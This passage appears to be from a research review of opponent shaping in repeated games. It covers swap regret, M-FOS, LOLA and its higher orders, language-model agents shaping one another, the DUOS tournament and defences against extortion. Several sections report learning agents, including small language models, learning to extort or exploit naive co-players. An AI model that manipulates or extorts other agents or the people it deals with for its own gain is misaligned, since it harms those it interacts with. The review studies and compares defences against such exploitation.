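The learner in this example has almost no regret, since no single column would have earned it more than about 0. But in the rounds when it played Right, it could have earned 1 by playing Middle. Swap regret captures this kind of mistake by measuring how much the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, every time it used that action, with the best substitute. Deng and colleagues prove that if average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. To see why, suppose we group the rounds by the learner's action. With no swap regret, each action is close to a best reply to the optimiser's average play in its group. Each group then looks like a Stackelberg commitment followed by a best reply, so the optimiser can't earn more in any group than it would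 from the best such commitment. If the learner has only two actions or the game is zero-sum, ordinary no-regret is enough to guarantee the same limit.

The prisoner's dilemma has two actions, so this cap applies to any learner with no regret over single moves. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in every round whatever the other player does, so such a learner must defect almost always, and no opponent can earn more than -2 against it in the long run. M-FOS could earn -0.51 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because a naive learner there chooses between policies instead of single moves, and judges each policy by how the other player would respond to it.

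A bound still exists at the level of policies. A learner that does at least as well as always defecting averages at least -2. The shaper must cooperate at least half as often as the learner does for the learner to average that much, so the shaper can average at most -0.5. M-FOS almost reached this bound over the whole run, but the naive learner averaged -2.14, less than always defecting guarantees, so it had positive regret over the run's 100 episodes. It also had positive regret in matching pennies, where a no-regret learner would have held M-FOS to about 0 in the long run.

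The theorems don't cover these learners. Gradient ascent on an IPD policy has no regret guarantee, because the payoff is not concave in the policy's parameters. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection beyond normal-form games to games such as auctions and poker, where payoffs are linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed. The five probabilities of an IPD policy don't satisfy this condition. For example, cooperating more often after mutual cooperation also changes how often mutual cooperation occurs.

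Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, study whether two players would choose algorithms that can't be exploited. They treat the choice of algorithm as a game, in which a pair of algorithms is in approximate equilibrium if neither player could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to another. They prove that two no-swap-regret learners can be in such an equilibrium only if some correlated equilibrium of the underlying game (a pattern of joint play from which neither player wants to deviate) gives both players their Stackelberg values. In almost all games without a pure Nash equilibrium, no correlated equilibrium does this, so at least one player would do better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

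The one-round prisoner's dilemma has a pure equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives both players their Stackelberg value of -2. Two no-swap-regret learners are therefore stable in the IPD, but they both defect. Neither can be extorted, but a partner can't lead them towards cooperation either. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) proves that no other algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret learner against every optimiser and clearly better against some. But it also cites other games in which both players benefit when the learner can be manipulated.

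Most of these results assume that the optimiser knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that without this knowledge, no optimiser can steer every no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome. An optimiser can steer a learner there if it knows enough about the learner's update rule to infer the payoffs from play. *Is Knowledge Power?* studies games in which both players choose their algorithms strategically. It shows that if one player knows the game fully, some equilibrium always gives that player its Stackelberg value, while in some games no equilibrium gives a less informed opponent its own Stackelberg value. If both players are uncertain about the game, however, the less informed one can sometimes reach its Stackelberg value when the better-informed one can't. M-FOS avoids the need for this information by training against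 copies of its opponent, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform against an opponent it has never met.

### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can shape each other. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to a model that reads text. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, in place of a recurrent network's memory. The opponent updates its weights after every episode of 20 rounds, and the shaper updates only after five episodes. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each move is a single token.

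Their IPD gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When one player exploits the other, the exploiter gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two naive learners ended at 1 each. A shaper earned 3.96 against a naive learner's 0.10, so by the end of training the opponent almost always cooperated and the shaper almost never did. With these payoffs, an extorter could earn at most about 3.67 against a best-replying opponent, so this shaper also went beyond extortion. It first cut its own cooperation to a level that kept the opponent cooperating, then slowly reduced it further.

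These scores come from games played after training, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged scores over the whole learning process, including the shaper's early sacrifices. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain the IPD result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner counts of the outcomes so far in the current episode, both players still ended with a payoff of 1. Shapers also did about equally well against opponents that initially cooperated 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

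In matching pennies the shaper won nearly every round, but the set-up helped it. Naive learners had settled into predictable play at the usual learning rate, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut their rate tenfold for this game, which made them learn more slowly than the shaper. They also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and opponents.

Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer, but they earn only 1 each if both do it. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, so the average across all pairs was 1.30 per player. With a shaper, every pair hunted stag and both players earned about 3.96. Both benefit because the shaper's best outcome is also its partner's.

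These experiments used one small model in two-player, two-action games without conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that agents able to signal or negotiate in words might shape each other differently. An opponent may be vulnerable even when its weights don't change. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers trained an agent against a varied set of simple opponents until it could work out a good reply to each one within an episode. They then froze its weights and trained a second agent against it alone, and the second agent learned to extort it.

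### Defences against extortion

The Cooperative AI Foundation article on M-FOS proposes several defences. One, described by Press and Dyson, is to punish the extorter by refusing to cooperate until it offers better terms. The article cites a 2022 paper by Milinski, which reports that some human players do this even though it lowers their own reward. None of the learners that M-FOS exploited did so. A naive learner can't, because punishing means accepting a lower reward now to change the other player's behaviour later, which is already a form of opponent shaping. It is also unclear whether punishment would work on a trained M-FOS agent. Its meta-policy is fixed after training, so it would back down only if it had learned to do so from opponents that punished it.

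The article also suggests refusing to deal with extorters or reporting them to a trusted authority, but tests neither. It further suggests training learners against M-FOS-style adversaries in advance. Lee and colleagues do something similar by repeatedly training new exploiters against their own method and adding them to its practice opponents. The article warns that if protection depends on having the more sophisticated learner, it will favour whoever can afford the most computing power.

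Of the proposals, a team reward has the most direct evidence. When M-FOS was trained to maximise both players' average reward instead of its own, it led every opponent tested to full cooperation. But the reward alone doesn't seem to explain this. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered giving their shaper the sum of both players' payoffs and report that this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. A shaper rewarded for the total scores higher by cooperating with a defector than by defecting too, so it has an incentive to cooperate unconditionally, and a naive learner will then exploit it. To reach full cooperation, the shaper has to withhold cooperation for a while, which lowers the team's reward in the meantime. M-FOS evidently learned to do this. Garcia Segura and colleagues instead raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to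 6, and every pair then cooperated. Whoever trains the shaper has to make either change, so neither protects someone facing a shaper trained to serve only its own interests.

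## What happens when both players shape

LOLA's forecast is wrong when the opponent also uses LOLA. A player can forecast a LOLA update instead, but that forecast is wrong if the opponent does the same, and the problem recurs at every higher order. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, asked where this sequence leads and whether two players could compute its limit directly.

### Higher-order LOLA and consistency

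Write L1 and L2 for the losses the players want to minimise, and h for an update. Order 0 is naive learning. Each higher order of LOLA (HOLA for short) assumes that the opponent is one order below:

h1⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = -α ∇₁L1(θ1, θ2 + h2⁽ⁿ⁾)

Here α is the look-ahead rate, the step size each player assumes for the other. Order 1 is LOLA. If the updates converge as the order n grows, Willi and colleagues call the limit consistent, because each player derives its update from the one the other player will actually make.

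Higher-order LOLA (HOLA) updates don't always converge as the order increases. In the tandem game, where two riders face opposite ways, naive riders stop wherever their forces satisfy x + y = 1. Willi and colleagues derived the update at every order for α = 1. Starting from one of those points, a naive rider doesn't change its force, a LOLA rider adds 4, an order-2 rider adds 12 and an order-3 rider adds 28. At each higher order, a rider expects a harder push from the other and pushes harder itself to make the other back off. HOLA also needs a higher derivative at each order, so the computation required grows quickly.

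COLA (Consistent LOLA) avoids the sequence by training two neural networks, one for each player's update, to minimise the mismatch between each update and the one that consistency requires. This needs only second derivatives, and in the tandem game it works even where HOLA diverges. The updates were less consistent in the IPD. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA learned a noisy variant of tit-for-tat and came close to the best total payoff, but at a low rate it defected, as did every other method in the comparison.

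Researchers had suspected that LOLA's "arrogance" came from its inaccurate model of the opponent, but Willi and colleagues proved that correcting the model doesn't eliminate it. The tandem game allows a check by hand. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the solution that HOLA approaches has x + y ≈ 1.17 and an average loss of 0.2 per rider. LOLA riders lose 4/9 each at that rate, and naive riders lose nothing on average. Making the riders' models of each other consistent therefore removes a little over half of the loss. The rest comes from shaping itself, since each rider still pushes to make the other yield.

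### Self-play in the meta-game

M-FOS agents learn by trial and error instead of forecasting the opponent's updates. When two of them train against each other, which Lu and colleagues call meta-self-play, each treats the other as part of its environment.

M-FOS avoids the derivatives but doesn't solve the strategic problem. Two M-FOS agents are ordinary learners in a general-sum meta-game, just as two naive learners are in the IPD, and the meta-game also has several equilibria. In one, both meta-policies choose constant defection whatever has happened so far. Which equilibrium two agents reach depends heavily on their initial meta-policies.

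Lu and colleagues therefore control how training starts. They took the idea from the tracing procedure, a game-theory method for choosing among equilibria, in which players begin with a shared guess about how others behave and then adjust to one another. In M-FOS, the shared guess is that the other player is a naive learner. An M-FOS agent meets a naive learner with probability λ and another M-FOS agent otherwise, and λ falls from 1 to 0 during training. Lee and colleagues report that in the published code for the IPD, λ reaches 0 after 667 of the 1,024 updates, so the last third of training is pure self-play.

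The two agents ended with -1.01 each per round, slightly better than the -1.09 of two LOLA learners, and their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. In Chicken they averaged -0.01, so they almost never crashed. In the Coin Game they scored 20.56 each, compared with 4.25 for two PPO learners.

When Lee and colleagues reran the curriculum, the IPD result held up well. The agents averaged 2.99 per round in a version where mutual cooperation scores 3. The Coin Game result was less reliable. With the original code, only one run in three reached the pass mark of about three quarters of the published score. When Lee and colleagues used their own version of the game, two runs did well and the third ended with a negative score. The Cooperative AI Foundation article had left open whether two M-FOS agents can learn to reach a bad outcome, and it seems they sometimes can.

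### Why extortion turns into cooperation

Practice on naive learners teaches an agent to exploit, but it also prepares two shapers to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues explain why, using five-number policies and exact gradients in the IPD.

Shapers trained against naive learners learned to extort them, even when the shapers started out always defecting. Meulemans and colleagues then paired two of these extorters, and both moved towards cooperation. Each extorter gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Holding out for the larger share earns nothing, because neither is a naive learner that will give in during the run.

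Shapers that trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection. No player in such a group updates between episodes, so a shaper never observes that reciprocating makes another player more cooperative. Groups that mixed shapers with naive learners reached cooperation, even when they started from constant defection. Shapers in these groups had an incentive to stop defecting because of the naive learners and to stop extorting because of the other shapers.

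This explains the M-FOS curriculum. While λ is high, the agents learn to extort, and as it falls, they push each other towards cooperation. It also suggests why training can end in pure self-play without collapsing, since both agents already reciprocate by then. Without the earlier stage, pure self-play would probably leave them defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a richer game, CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can briefly freeze the other. Shapers trained with COALA-PG in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less than shapers trained with the M-FOS rule.

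### Varied opponents instead of naive learners

In a mixed group, someone has to decide which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* reports that training against varied opponents can replace this arrangement. The researchers trained recurrent networks on 100-round games of the IPD. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy defined by five random probabilities. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it was facing.

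The agents came to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. They ended up defecting when the researchers removed the random policies, and also when the random policies remained but the agents knew from the start of each game who their opponent was.

The second result is more informative because those agents met exactly the same opponents but had no reason to infer an opponent's policy from its play. An agent that does infer it adapts within a single game, which makes it a fast learner that others can extort. Its weights change slowly over many games, and through those changes it can learn to extort others. Every agent is then both victim and shaper, which creates the pressure towards cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues describe.

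The last step is not fully reliable. When the researchers paired extorters that used a standard policy-gradient method, the pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later fell back into defection. The experiments also cover only small networks in one game, so the suggestion that large language models might learn to cooperate this way is still a conjecture.

### The DUOS tournament

The Cooperative AI Foundation article concluded from M-FOS's self-play that a world full of M-FOS agents would be "maximally pro-social". The tournament Lee and colleagues ran in 2026 allows a harder test because it pits trained agents against opponents they did not train with.

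Lee and colleagues' own entrant, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), replaces the gradient step with a learned update. After each 20-round match, a network takes the agent's own record of play and payoff table as input, and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. It has no access to the opponent's policy or payoffs. They trained the network to maximise the agent's reward over a lifetime of 100 matches, initially against copies of itself, naive learners and two nearly constant players.

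Each of the five games had its own tournament. In the four matrix games, each pairing played 128 lifetimes of 50 matches. An entrant's score is its average reward against the others, excluding copies of itself, rescaled so that the best entrant in each game gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Four methods played all five games.

| | IPD | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
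| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Naive | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

M-FOS came third, although it had access to its opponents' exact policies in the matrix games and DUOS did not. This M-FOS had trained only against naive learners. In the IPD, where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 3, it earned 3.88 against a naive learner but only 1.42 against SHAPER and 1.66 against a version of LOLA. The 2022 agent that exploited LOLA had trained against LOLA, and training against naive learners evidently doesn't teach an agent to do the same.

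This M-FOS did even worse in self-play. On a scale where DUOS gets 1 and the worst entrant gets 0, two copies of it scored 0.005 in the IPD, below two naive learners at 0.031. M-FOS agents from the meta-self-play curriculum scored 1.028. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so M-FOS's cooperation with itself depends on how it was trained, and agents trained only against naive learners would defect against each other.

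Lee and colleagues got the good score by pairing two agents that had trained together in the same run, and they didn't enter the curriculum version in the tournament. It is unknown whether the curriculum version would cooperate with an M-FOS agent from a different run or with some other shaper.

In self-play, DUOS's players cooperated in 93.4% of rounds, and they also cooperated with copies from other training runs. Against a naive learner, the same rule led DUOS to cooperate in only 16.4% of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed these lifetimes with DUOS's final policy in place from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy had drawn it into cooperating.

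In self-play, Lee and colleagues credited both copies of DUOS with the average of the two players' rewards. DUOS was therefore partly trained on a team reward, so its cooperation with copies of itself is not evidence that selfish shapers learn to cooperate. The M-FOS curriculum is better evidence on that point, because each of its agents trained only on its own reward.

### Two leaders in one game

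M-FOS came first in Stag Hunt and last in Chicken. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory that fits this pattern. It shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate the strategy of a Stackelberg leader, who commits to a policy and expects the other player to choose the best reply. M-FOS does the same to the extent that its opponent plays best replies.

Two leaders do well in Stag Hunt because both commit to the stag. In Chicken, a leader drives straight and expects the other player to swerve, so if both lead, each expects a payoff of 1 and gets -100. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the two leaders' strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium. By this definition, Chicken and the full IPD are both non-coincidental. They identify extortion as the leader's strategy in the full IPD, and the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate rather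 than extort back.

M-FOS and SHAPER did badly against each other in the tournament's milder version of Chicken. In this game, players get 0 each if they crash and 3 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. M-FOS earned 3.91 against the naive learner but only 0.06 against SHAPER, which earned 0.26. Both had practised only on naive learners. The naive learner did better against M-FOS than any other entrant, earning 0.98, because it gave way.

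DUOS had trained on the IPD and played Chicken without retraining. It mostly refused to yield to M-FOS, which led to crashes, and it earned 0.11 against it. A version that Lee and colleagues trained on Chicken did yield, and earned 0.98. In a field without SHAPER, yielding raised DUOS's overall score from 1.81 to 2.11, but it raised M-FOS's from 1.60 to 2.31, because always yielding rewards other shapers for driving straight. It also made DUOS much easier to exploit for an opponent trained specifically to do so.

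Levi and colleagues propose changing the leader's aim. A leader might maximise the lower of the two rewards, or minimise the difference between them, while still expecting a selfish best reply. In the tandem game, with forces limited to between -2 and 3, two selfish leaders get -30 each, and two leaders that maximise the lower reward get 0 each. If only one is selfish, the selfish leader gets -6.24 and the other gets -11.24. Even a selfish player should therefore give up the selfish aim, because it does worse with it whichever of these aims the other has.

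That isn't true of every game, and no single aim works in all of them. Levi and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Function Search, tries several aims over repeated episodes and favours those that have earned the player the most. In Chicken, using an exact form of LOLA to shape, it learned to pursue the selfish aim against a naive learner and to avoid it against a copy of itself. The algorithm still needs repeated practice with the opponent, which two strangers meeting for the first time in Chicken may not get.

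Levi and colleagues exclude meta-self-play from their analysis, and Lu and colleagues' score of -0.01 in Chicken suggests that they were right to do so. Two M-FOS agents that train together can learn to avoid both leading at once, whereas the theory describes agents that learned to lead against followers and then meet another leader.

### More than two players

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended SHAPER to groups of three to five players. A single shaper among naive learners usually raised the group's total reward, partly by exploiting the others. The shaper's advantage shrank as the group grew, particularly in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

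Adding shapers helped in some games and hurt in others. In the IPD, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell once shapers became the majority. Souly and colleagues attribute the fall to too many shapers exploiting too few naive learners. In Snowdrift, where one player has to shovel a road that everyone uses, more shapers raised the total because they only had to get a naive learner to shovel. In Stag Hunt and a resource-sharing game, two shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one cooperating and the other free-riding, but larger groups failed to coordinate.

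Souly and colleagues evolved these shapers in fixed groups, so each one trained with the same partners it would later play with. Shapers that met as strangers would lack this advantage, which makes the failures in larger groups more worrying.

### Shaping M-FOS itself

A trained M-FOS agent is another environment to a second learner, so the meta-game construction can be applied again to train a "Meta-M-FOS" against it. The Cooperative AI Foundation article, which Lu and several other shaping researchers commented on, conjectures that Meta-M-FOS would learn to exploit M-FOS. The article doesn't test this, and Lee and colleagues didn't train exploiters against M-FOS either.

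Some indirect evidence suggests that a finished M-FOS agent could be extorted. In the matching pennies tournament, SHAPER won 0.35 points per round from M-FOS without ever having practised against it. Meulemans and colleagues trained COALA-PG agents against agents using the M-FOS rule, and the COALA-PG agents shaped them into cooperating. This shows that M-FOS agents can be steered while they are learning, but not that they can be extorted after training.

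The best evidence on whether training can remove such weaknesses comes from DUOS. Lee and colleagues trained it for six rounds against purpose-built exploiters, which had a large advantage because they saw DUOS's policy for each match before choosing their own. To measure how exploitable it remained, Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter against the finished DUOS and compared the exploiter's reward with that of a safe reference strategy, which was random play in matching pennies and tit-for-tat in the IPD.

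In matching pennies, the exploiter's extra reward fell in all ten runs, from an average of 0.376 to 0.144 per round. DUOS went from beating three of its six tournament opponents in that game to beating all six, including M-FOS and SHAPER. In the IPD, the extra reward fell from 0.106 to 0.078, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Each round of this training moves up one level in the same hierarchy as HOLA, but through practice instead of differentiation. Six rounds removed about 60% of the weakness in matching pennies, but a new exploiter still found the rest.
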